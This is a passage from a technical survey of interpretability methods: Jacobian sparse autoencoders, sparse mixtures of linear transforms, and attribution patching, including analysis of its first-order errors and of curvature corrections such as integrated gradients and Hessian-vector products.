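The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The last is an L1 penalty (a sum of absolute values) weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs would train independently.

The full Jacobian would be far too large for this. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Only the entries that link an active input latent to an active output latent can be nonzero, which leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ per token. The TopK step at the start of $f_s$ guarantees this by making the derivative zero for every inactive input latent. It doesn't change the latents themselves, since all but 32 are already zero. Without it, the derivative would include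 the effect of switching on latents that the SAE had left off.

Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions of the active input latents and the rows of $E$ the encoder vectors of the active output latents. The 1,024 entries are then

$$J_s = (E\,W_{\text{out}})\;\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(z))\;(W_{\text{in}}D).$$

The Jacobian between SAE features is the ordinary MLP Jacobian multiplied by a dictionary on each side. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes on one GPU, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian sparsity penalty adds only about 9% to the training time.

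Farnik and colleagues initially fed the MLP the first SAE's reconstruction, so the second SAE's training data changed whenever the first SAE did. To keep training stable, they instead gave the MLP its true input, so both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the original model.

### Results on Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens for each pair of SAEs. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a penalty weight of about $\lambda = 0.5$ made the Jacobian far sparser than that of ordinary SAEs, while the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the best compromise between sparsity and reconstruction was around $\lambda = 1$. Larger weights damaged the reconstructions, almost entirely in the output SAE, and they did not determine why. When they used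 the same weight in every layer, reconstructions were worse in middle layers than in early and late ones, so each layer may need its own weight.

The penalty did not make individual latents harder to interpret. Farnik and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it most, then had a model use the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens. Latents from Jacobian and ordinary SAEs got very similar scores.

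These scores don't show that the latents reflect anything the model has learned. Members of the same team had previously found that ordinary SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. The team therefore trained Jacobian SAEs on a randomly re-initialized model as a control. The Jacobian was clearly sparser in the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty also had a larger relative effect there. This suggests that some of the sparsity comes from training. But the measure counts entries above fixed thresholds, so it also depends on their overall magnitude, which random weights may change.

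The connections themselves were harder to explain. One of the strongest in Pythia-410M joins an input latent and an output latent that both respond to words such as "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t". This connection is easy to describe, but describing it doesn't explain what the MLP adds, since both latents carry the same information. Farnik and colleagues found most of the strongest pairs interpretable, but they consider how to interpret pairs properly an unsolved problem.

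### Fewer connections or weaker ones

If the Jacobian's entries are equally large, setting half of them to zero halves an L1 penalty on them. Shrinking every entry to half its size also halves the penalty, but leaves just as many connections to explain.

The easiest way to shrink the Jacobian's entries would be to halve every input decoder vector $d_j$ and double the latents' activations, which would halve every entry without changing the reconstructions. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each decoder vector to length 1 after every training step. The same rescaling also prevents training from shrinking the entries by lowering the output SAE's latent activations, because the output decoder vectors can't grow to compensate.

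If the overall size of the Jacobian stays the same, the penalty favours a few large entries. For example, if the squares of 1,024 entries add up to 1, their absolute values add up to 32 when all the entries are equal and to 1 when only one is nonzero.

To check what happened in practice, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian,

$$\|J_s\|_p = \Big(\sum_{ij} |J_{s,ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

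Shrinking every entry of the Jacobian by the same factor lowers all of its $p$-norms by that factor. If small entries disappear and large ones remain, the norms with low $p$ fall, while those with high $p$ barely change because they depend mostly on the largest entries. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, Farnik and colleagues found that mostly the small entries disappeared, along with a slight overall shrinkage. They report this check for only one layer of their smallest model.

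Their data on individual pairs of latents also show a few large Jacobian entries among many small ones. The table gives the average absolute value of each pair's entry when both latents are active.

| Model and layer | Median over pairs | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

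In Pythia-410M, the connection between the two "didn" latents reaches 0.40, nearly 600 times the median. Sparsity figures from different models are hard to compare because one of the main measures counts the Jacobian entries above 0.01. The table shows that this threshold is close to a typical entry in Pythia-70M but about 15 times a typical entry in Pythia-410M.

The penalty also falls just as much when large contributions from different neurons cancel as when the neurons contribute nothing. If they cancel only because of the neurons' slopes at one input, the connection may reappear at another input where the slopes differ.

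### How linear the map between latents is

A Jacobian entry near zero shows only that a small change in the input latent has little effect on the output latent. Farnik and colleagues argue that in their setting the entry also predicts the effect of large changes, because $f_s$ is mostly linear. To test this, they varied one input latent, held the others fixed, and recorded one output latent. Among 10,000 pairs in Pythia-70M, 88% of the curves were straight lines. Another 10% were flat on one side of a threshold and straight on the other, with a jump at the threshold. The remaining 2% had other shapes, but most of these were still close to linear. Linear curves were more common with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, so the penalty also favours latents on which the MLP acts linearly.

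In Pythia-410M, subtracting 1 from an input latent changed an output latent by an amount nearly equal in size to the Jacobian entry in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Subtracting 1 is a substantial change, since the median input latent has a value of 2.5.

This figure is less reassuring than it looks because most entries are close to zero, so most pairs only test whether a negligible connection stays negligible. A success rate for the large entries alone would be more informative. With 1,024 pairs per token, a 2.3% failure rate means about 24 wrong pairs per token, and the failures can be large. In Pythia-70M, most failures had an entry near zero but a large change in the output latent. Typically, the output latent had been close to its threshold, and the intervention pushed it out of the top 32, so its value dropped to zero.

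The intervention is also small relative to the MLP's whole input. The decoder vectors have length 1, so subtracting 1 from a latent moves the MLP's input by a distance of 1. In Pythia-410M, LayerNorm gives this input a length of about 32 before it applies its learned scales. If those scales are close to 1, the step is about 3% of the input's length.

If all 32 active latents had the median value and perpendicular directions, removing them together would move the input by $2.5\sqrt{32} \approx 14$. The leading error grows with the square of the distance, so this error would be about 200 times as large as in the test for a neuron equally sensitive to both displacements.

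Joint changes can cause errors even when every single-latent curve is a straight line. Suppose an output latent is the product of two input latents, $s_y = ab$. It is exactly linear in each input when the other is fixed, so it would pass the test. But if both inputs are 2.5, the output is 6.25, and the Jacobian predicts that setting both to zero will lower it by 12.5, twice the true amount. The "Nobel" and "Peace" neuron is a similar case. Farnik and colleagues also measured second derivatives and found that nearly all were close to zero, but they again changed only one latent at a time, so their measurements cover the diagonal of the Hessian in the latent basis and leave out the interactions between latents.

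The Jacobian also can't predict which inactive latents will switch on, because their entries are zero by construction, however close the latents are to entering the top 32. A patch from another prompt usually switches some latents off and others on, so a map between the currently active latents covers only part of the patch's effect.

Farnik and colleagues tested only plain GELU MLPs and expect the extension to gated MLPs to be fairly easy. For the calculation that seems right. Substituting the gated Jacobian gives

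$$J_s = E\,W_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(Gx) \odot Ux)\,GD + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma(Gx))\,UD\big],$$

which needs only one more large matrix product. The linearity result may not carry over, however. If one latent mainly affects the gate and another the linear branch, the neuron responds to them much like the product $ab$.

### Testing the connections by removing them

*SCALAR* tests sparsity by removing connections. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a path from zero to the current activation. Then, for many values of $n$, it keeps only the strongest $n$ connections and measures how much the model's predictions change. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means fewer connections are needed to preserve the predictions. To compute each output latent, the test sets all of its unconnected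 input latents to zero at once, so it includes the joint changes that the single-latent tests leave out.

In a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs improved the total score, where lower is better, by 8.5% over ordinary TopK SAEs. They lowered the score by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers but raised it by 14% in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, with a very wide margin of error. *SCALAR* attributes this to a poorly tuned penalty and notes that the scores in that layer are tiny. The total gain is small compared with the large drop in big Jacobian entries that Farnik and colleagues report, but the toy model, a character-level model trained on Shakespeare, may not behave like Pythia.

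*SCALAR* also extends the method from the MLP alone to the MLP with its normalization and residual connection. LayerNorm makes every entry of its output depend on every entry of its input, which *SCALAR* considers too expensive to include in the Jacobian during training. The toy model therefore uses DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately and has a diagonal Jacobian $H$. For this larger block the entries become

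$$J_s = E\,D + E\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(z))\,W_{\text{in}}\,H\,D.$$

The first term is the direct path through the residual stream, and it is the same at every input where both latents are active. Replacing LayerNorm may be unnecessary, since multiplying its Jacobian by 32 decoder vectors should take little compute.

Jacobian SAEs did not train effectively across whole transformer blocks, which also contain attention. For whole blocks, *SCALAR* proposes Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE reuses the dictionaries of all earlier layers and adds new latents. A feature that passes through a layer unchanged can then keep the same latent instead of connecting to several new ones. Across whole blocks, these SAEs improved the score by 63% when it was measured relative to the number of possible connections, but made the absolute score 29% worse. The relative improvement is partly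 due to their larger dictionaries, since adding unused latents also improves the relative score.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Jacobian SAEs look for features that make the original MLP's connections sparse. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, instead replace the MLP with a set of linear maps, only a few of which are active at each token:

$$f(x) = \sum_t a_t(x)\, U_t V_t\, x, \qquad a_t(x) = \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t).$$

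The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, and the matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ specify what it does. Training works as it does for a transcoder, with the penalty applied to active transforms. A transform can write in many directions depending on its input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in one. For example, one transform could apply the same change to many features, while a transcoder might need a separate feature for each case.

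The replacement's own Jacobian is

$$J(x) = \sum_t \Big[a_t(x)\,U_tV_t + \phi'(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,(U_tV_t\,x)\,e_t^{\top}\Big].$$

The first term is the linear map with the activations held fixed, and the second comes from changes in the activations. A transcoder with 32 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 32. The transforms Lindsey and colleagues used have ranks from 32 to 512, so even one active transform can match more of the original MLP's Jacobian. In an 18-layer model, the transforms' Jacobians had a higher cosine similarity to the MLP's than those of transcoders with the same number of active units. Their similarity also fell less than the transcoders' as the replacements got larger.

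On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, again at an equal number of active units. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that poor tuning may have hurt the largest transcoders. The comparison also favours the mixtures because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one unit, the same as a transcoder feature that writes in a single direction. Total parameter counts were equal, but the mixtures use many more parameters per active unit.

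Lindsey and colleagues could interpret when a transform is active about as easily as they could interpret a transcoder feature. For example, one transform is active on Spanish text. They had more trouble understanding what a transform does. They trained SAEs before and after the layer and listed the pairs of latents that each transform connects most strongly, but the lists made little sense. They suspect this is due to the same interference that produces large weights between unrelated transcoder features. Attribution graphs for single prompts gave clearer results, though some connections explained little. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was also about France.

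## Estimating interventions by gradients, and where the error comes from

The Jacobian between two sets of features covers a single layer. Taking the same derivative through all the remaining layers to one output score gives an estimate of how much patching an activation would change that score. Such estimates are useful because large models have too many activations to patch one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

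### One backward pass for every patch

Suppose an activation has the value $a$ in the run we want to patch and $a'$ in the run on the other prompt. The patch moves it by $\delta = a' - a$. Let $M$ be the output score, such as a logit difference, as a function of this one activation, with later layers free to respond. Attribution patching, the method that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates the effect of the patch to first order:

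$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta .$$

A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the displacements for all activations. One backward pass from the score gives the gradient at every activation, because backpropagation computes all of these gradients in a single pass. Each estimate then takes only a dot product. For the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, exact patching of every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

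The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run requires the gradient on the corrupted prompt, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run requires the gradient on the clean prompt. The two estimates can differ a lot even for the same pair of prompts.

First-order estimates are additive within a layer. The estimate for an MLP layer's output is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, and the estimate for a head is the sum over its positions. True effects don't have to be additive. For example, in the "Nobel" and "Peace" neuron, removing both words lowers the output no more than removing one.

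### Gradient times activation

Another common score multiplies the gradient by the activation. This is attribution patching with a patch that sets the activation to zero. Then $\delta = -a$ and the estimated effect is $-\nabla M(a) \cdot a$, so gradient times activation estimates how much $M$ would fall if the activation were set to zero. The contributions in the feature traces had this form, with a latent's score in place of the model's output.

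The two scores can differ sharply. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on one prompt and 4.5 on the other, and the gradient is 2. Gradient times activation is 10, while attribution patching predicts that the patch will lower the score by 1. If the neuron had the value 5 on both prompts, perhaps because it responds to any English text, attribution patching would give zero, but gradient times activation would still be 10.

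The two numbers differ because they estimate different effects. Gradient times activation estimates how much the output depends on the neuron being active at all, while attribution patching estimates how much the neuron contributes to the difference between the prompts. The linear approximation is more likely to fail for gradient times activation because setting the activation to zero changes it more than patching does. In this example the change is ten times as large, so the leading error term is 100 times as large.

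### The terms that a first-order estimate leaves out

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L\,|\delta|^3 .$$

Here $E$ is the true effect minus the estimate, $H$ is the Hessian of the output score with respect to the patched activation, and $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change along the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$. The remainder shrinks faster than the quadratic term as $\delta$ gets smaller, so the quadratic term accounts for nearly all of the error when $\delta$ is small enough.

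A patch can easily be too long for the quadratic term to dominate the error, although Zhang and Wang call that term dominant. On the plateau curve described earlier, it makes up only about a third of the error. One attention head in GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. In a task where the model has to say which of two people received something, the head's average effect was 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate only to 0.404. The head ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect and 27th by attribution patching.

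To test the bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from the Hessian at three points along each path. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the failures in GPT-2 small were in layer 0. Some failures may have occurred because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest, which would make the estimated $L$ too small.

The sign of the curvature determines whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the score is the log-probability of the correct token, and the model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, the slope of the score with respect to the logit difference is ½.

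| Change in logit difference | Predicted change in log-probability | True change |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | +2 | +0.675 |
| −4 | −2 | −3.325 |

The log-probability curve lies below its tangents because it is concave, so the gradient overestimates gains and underestimates losses. Here it predicts three times the true gain in one direction and only 60% of the true loss in the other. For a convex curve, the errors are reversed. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, so using it as the score removes this source of curvature.

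Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching doesn't work when the score is the KL divergence from the unpatched output. Its gradient is zero when nothing has been patched, so every estimate is zero.

### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues propose using attribution patching as a filter. A researcher ranks all components by the size of their estimated effects, then patches the top ones exactly. This exposes any overestimates, but a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate never gets tested. They therefore focus on these false negatives and identify two common causes.

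One source of error is saturation, where the activation starts on a flat part of a nonlinear function and the patch moves it off that part. In an attention head, patching one token's key (the vector compared with the query) changes that token's attention weight along a logistic curve. Suppose the token's score is 6 above the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the score by 8 reduces the weight by 0.878, to 0.119. The slope at the start is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.020, about 45 times too small.

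The reverse patch starts at a weight of 0.119, where the slope is 0.105. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.840, which is close to the true 0.878. So saturation can ruin the estimate in one direction while leaving it nearly correct in the other. If the slope is near zero at both ends, both estimates fail.

To avoid the problem, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and apply the gradient only to the rest of the model. If a patched query or key changes a head's attention weights from $A_k$ to $A'_k$, the estimate is

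$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}.$$

Recomputing the softmax for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The team tested this on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts, one about which country Barcelona is in and one about Beijing. Ordinary attribution patching badly underestimated the effects of many queries and keys, often ones whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors.

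MLP neurons saturate too. If a patch raises a GELU neuron's pre-activation from −4 to 3, the neuron's output rises by 2.996. The slope at −4 is −0.0005, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.0035. As with attention, this error can be avoided by computing the neuron's new output exactly and linearizing only the computation after it.

When the patch targets the neuron itself, this remedy amounts to patching its post-activation. Patching a neuron's pre-activation or its post-activation has the same true effect, but the gradient at the post-activation doesn't include the activation function's slope. Kramár and colleagues chose post-activations for their experiments because this makes the score a more linear function of the patched value.

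### Cancellation between paths

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 10% too large in magnitude for the indirect one, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which is ten times too small.

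Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with a procedure they call GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell| .$$

Suppose the model in the example has 25 layers and the indirect path runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The other 23 passes give 0.1 each, so the combined score is $12.3/24 \approx 0.51$. This score is five times the ordinary estimate, which may be enough to get the component tested, but it is only half the size of the true effect and does not show the effect's sign.

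The team compared direct and total effects for neurons in Pythia-12B to show that cancellation happens in practice. Of the three neurons that were the worst false negatives corrected by GradDrop, one had a direct effect 5.35 times its total effect and another had a direct effect 12.2 times its total. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of about 9% in the indirect effect is as large as the total effect. Cancellation also depends on the prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompt pairs.

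Interactions between heads can also make an estimate too large. Nanda discusses the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when another head stops working. Their nonlinear response nearly cancels the effect of a full patch, but it doesn't cancel the slope at the starting point. Attribution patching can therefore give a large score to a head whose removal hardly changes the output. Nanda sees some value in this, since the score highlights a head that would look unimportant under exact patching.

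### Large activations and normalization

Nanda compared attribution patching with exact patching in GPT-2 small on the task with two people. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. Patching the whole residual stream at a position replaces everything later layers read there. The first MLP layer in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and Nanda doubts that a linear approximation can describe a jump from one token to another.

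Normalization makes large patches harder to estimate. Kramár and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that only rescales its input to length 1. At the starting vector $(1, 0)$, the tangent map sends any change along the first axis to zero. If a patch replaces the vector with $(0, 1)$, the true output is $(0, 1)$ but the tangent map predicts $(1, 1)$, so the error is as long as the true output. Holding the scale factor fixed gives the right answer here because both vectors have length 1.

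For a short move, fixing the scale factor usually makes the estimate worse. If the patch is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the tangent map has an error of 0.012 and the fixed-scale map has an error of 0.094. In this toy model, the fixed scale is better when the two vectors have the same length, or when they are more than 60° apart and the patch is not unusually long. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect fixing the scale to help with residual stream patches but not with patches to single neurons or heads. They haven't tested this on real models.

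### Poor estimates can still give useful rankings

Syed and colleagues measured how well attribution patching predicts the effects of patching edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the estimated and true effects were only weakly related, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line, so the slope alone doesn't show this. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and dividing the slope by 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.02 between the spreads of the true and estimated effects. The estimates were about as large as the true effects overall but were often wrong for individual edges.

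The gradient clearly overestimated the effect of patching some edges. For one outlier, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference. The curve was concave and steepest at the start, so the initial slope predicted a much larger increase than the full patch produced. The curves for the other outliers they examined had the same shape. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so MLP curvature can't be the cause.

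The rankings were still useful. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute estimates and compared them with circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, this recovered the circuits better than ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time with exact patching. The comparison is rough because the circuits found by hand are imperfect.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's rankings of components with those from exact patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, which patched groups or random subsets of components. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. They didn't measure how accurate the estimated effect sizes were.

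In Zhang and Wang's data, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (Kendall's $\tau$) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across tasks and models. For GPT-2 small on the two-person task, attribution patching's top 10 heads included 8 of the 10 most important. Such errors matter much less when the estimates are used to shortlist 50 heads than when a conclusion depends on one head's exact score.

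### Does the error come from the neuron or from the network after it?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the network responds after the patched component and not from that component's own nonlinearity. In three model families, they compared the second derivative of the output score with the second derivative of the component's activation function. The first was 2 to 66 times as large as the second, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

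The chain rule shows why this comparison doesn't settle the question. Let $a = \sigma(z)$ be a neuron's output, and let $m(a)$ be the score that the rest of the model computes from it. The curvature with respect to the pre-activation is

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = m'(a)\,\sigma''(z) + m''(a)\,\sigma'(z)^2 .$$

The term with $\sigma''$ comes from the curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the term with $m''$ comes from the curvature of the network after it. Zhang and Wang's local correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(z)\delta^2$, leaves out the factor $m'(a)$, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the score. Because this factor can be very small and varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, $\sigma''(z)$ alone could be nearly uncorrelated with the total curvature, even if the rest of the network were linear.

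Suppose a patch moves a GELU neuron's pre-activation from 0 to 2, and the rest of the model computes $m(a) = 0.1a + 0.005a^2$ from the neuron's activation $a$. Since $m$ is almost linear, most of the curvature comes from the neuron.

| Estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.215 | |
| Gradient at the pre-activation | 0.100 | −53% |
| Same, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(z)\delta^2$ | 1.696 | +690% |
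| Same, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}m'(a)\sigma''(z)\delta^2$ instead | 0.260 | +21% |
| Gradient at the post-activation | 0.195 | −9% |

The correction without $m'(a)$ fails about as badly as the one Zhang and Wang tested, even though the neuron is the main source of the error.

Zhang and Wang also argue that the score should inherit little of a neuron's curvature because most of the path after the neuron is linear. But a linear path passes on all of that curvature, multiplied by $m'(a)$. A mostly linear path would also be unlikely to cause most of the error.

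Their own measurements are a better test. They include the median relative error of attribution patching for several kinds of activation, and how much of that error a second-order correction removes.

| Patched activation | Model | First-order error | Reduction from second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, pre-activation | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 67% |
| Neurons, post-activation | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 7% |
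| Neurons, pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 56% |
| Neurons, post-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 2% |
| Attention head outputs | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 72% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 70% |
| MLP layer outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 68% |

Most of the error in gradient estimates for single neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function, not from later layers. The median error is about 35% for patches made before the activation function and about 5% for patches made after it. Both kinds of patch pass through the same later layers, so those layers can't explain the difference. The comparison is slightly loose for Pythia-410M, because its two medians come from samples of different sizes, but the gap is the same in Pythia-2.8B, where the samples are equal in size.

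Another of their experiments supports this. They measured the error for 128 pre-activations in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the last layer if numbering starts at 0. With a raw logit as the score, only the final normalization lies between these neurons and the score, and changing one neuron should barely affect its scale factor. The error was still 33.3%. Switching to log-probability, which adds the curvature of the final softmax, raised it to 40.9%.

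The second-order correction works well on pre-activations because it uses the full second derivative, which includes the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. We therefore can't infer from its success which source of error matters more. On Pythia-410M, taking the gradient at the post-activation reduces the error to 4.3%, compared with 11.7% for the corrected pre-activation estimate, and needs no second derivatives.

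Zhang and Wang also found that AtP\*, which combines softmax recomputation and GradDrop, lowered the error on pre-activations only from 35.2% to 33.8%. They present this as a limit of local corrections, but the recomputation applies to attention queries and keys, so it doesn't correct the linear approximation of the neuron's GELU. They also had to reimplement the method, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block gradients through one whole layer at a time.

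Their diagnosis fits the other activations in the table better. A head's output, an MLP layer's output and the residual stream have no activation function of their own left to pass through, so all of the error must arise later. The error is large for the residual stream and whole MLP outputs, as Nanda's results on large activations would suggest. The GPT-2 head with the estimate of 0.174 is another such case.

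But "later" includes the MLP layers that follow. A patch to the residual stream changes the pre-activations of thousands of neurons in every subsequent layer, and each neuron has a nonlinear activation function. Zhang and Wang's measurements don't separate these MLPs from attention, normalization and the final softmax. Since Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to its MLP layers, later MLPs may supply much of the curvature that Zhang and Wang attribute to the downstream network. One could check this by recomputing the Hessian while holding each type of layer fixed in turn.

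## Correcting gradient estimates for curvature

Attribution patching predicts almost no change in the output of the GELU neuron whose pre-activation rises from −4 to 3, but the true change is 2.996. AtP\*, which combines softmax recomputation with GradDrop, lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9% when Zhang and Wang reimplemented it. But if many later layers each contribute a little curvature, there is no single function to recompute exactly. Other corrections use gradients from further along the path between the original and patched activations, second derivatives, or a few exact patches.

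### Averaging the gradient along the path

Suppose the activation moves in a straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and $t$ is the fraction of the way it has covered. The score then changes at the rate $\nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta$, and adding up this rate over the whole path gives the full effect of the patch:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt .$$

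By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along the path gives the exact effect, however curved $M$ is. Integrated gradients approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at $S$ points on the path, and the estimate approaches the full effect as $S$ grows. When the path starts on a plateau, the gradient there is nearly zero, but some later points fall on the jump, so the average includes change that the starting gradient misses.

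*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that with $S$ steps, the error shrinks as $1/S$ if each gradient is taken at the end of its step and as $1/S^2$ if it is taken at the midpoint, with no extra computation. For the neuron that rises from −4 to 3, five gradients at the ends of the steps give 3.701, and five at the midpoints give 2.998.

Using a separate path for each component takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so evaluating ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate this at about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten-point integrated gradients takes roughly 30 times as much computation as exact patching. With separate paths, the method is therefore useful for checking other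 estimates but not for saving computation.

### One path for all edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, economize by using a single path for the whole model. Their method, EAP-IG, extends edge attribution patching (EAP), the version of attribution patching that scores connections between components. It blends the token embeddings $x$ of the clean prompt with the embeddings $x'$ of the corrupted one, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

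$$(a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, $L$ is the loss, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. Five forward and backward passes then score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, where separate paths would take five passes per edge. The blends also make the KL divergence usable as a loss, because its gradient is zero only on the clean prompt itself.

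With a shared path, however, the average no longer converges to the effect of patching one edge, because everything else changes along the path too. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + 2p - 3)$, which detects "Nobel" and "Peace" together, integrated gradients correctly gives a drop of 1 on a path that removes only "Nobel". On a path that removes both words together, the neuron switches off a quarter of the way along, so the average slope for each word is 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of removing both words, but each is half the effect of removing that word alone, no matter how many steps are used.

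Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by building circuits, small sets of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They replaced the activations on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original performance remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits did as well as EAP's or better. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On the two-person task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, whereas circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

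EAP-IG was better than EAP mainly at picking out the 50 or so most important edges, not at estimating scores accurately overall. Its scores correlated better with exact patching scores than EAP's did, but its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG also needs a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one token by token, so it is hard to apply to ordinary text.

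### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the curvature at the starting point. The Hessian of a large activation is too big to compute, but the correction needs only its product with the displacement:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient $g = \nabla M(a)$, keeping the record of the computation so that the software can differentiate $g$ in turn.
2. Take the dot product $g \cdot \delta$, which is the ordinary attribution patching estimate.
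3. Differentiate $g \cdot \delta$ with respect to $a$. The result is $H\delta$, the Hessian-vector product.
4. Add $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta \cdot (H\delta)$ to the estimate.

For a long patch, they divide the displacement into $K$ equal steps $s = \delta/K$ and repeat the procedure at the start of each one:

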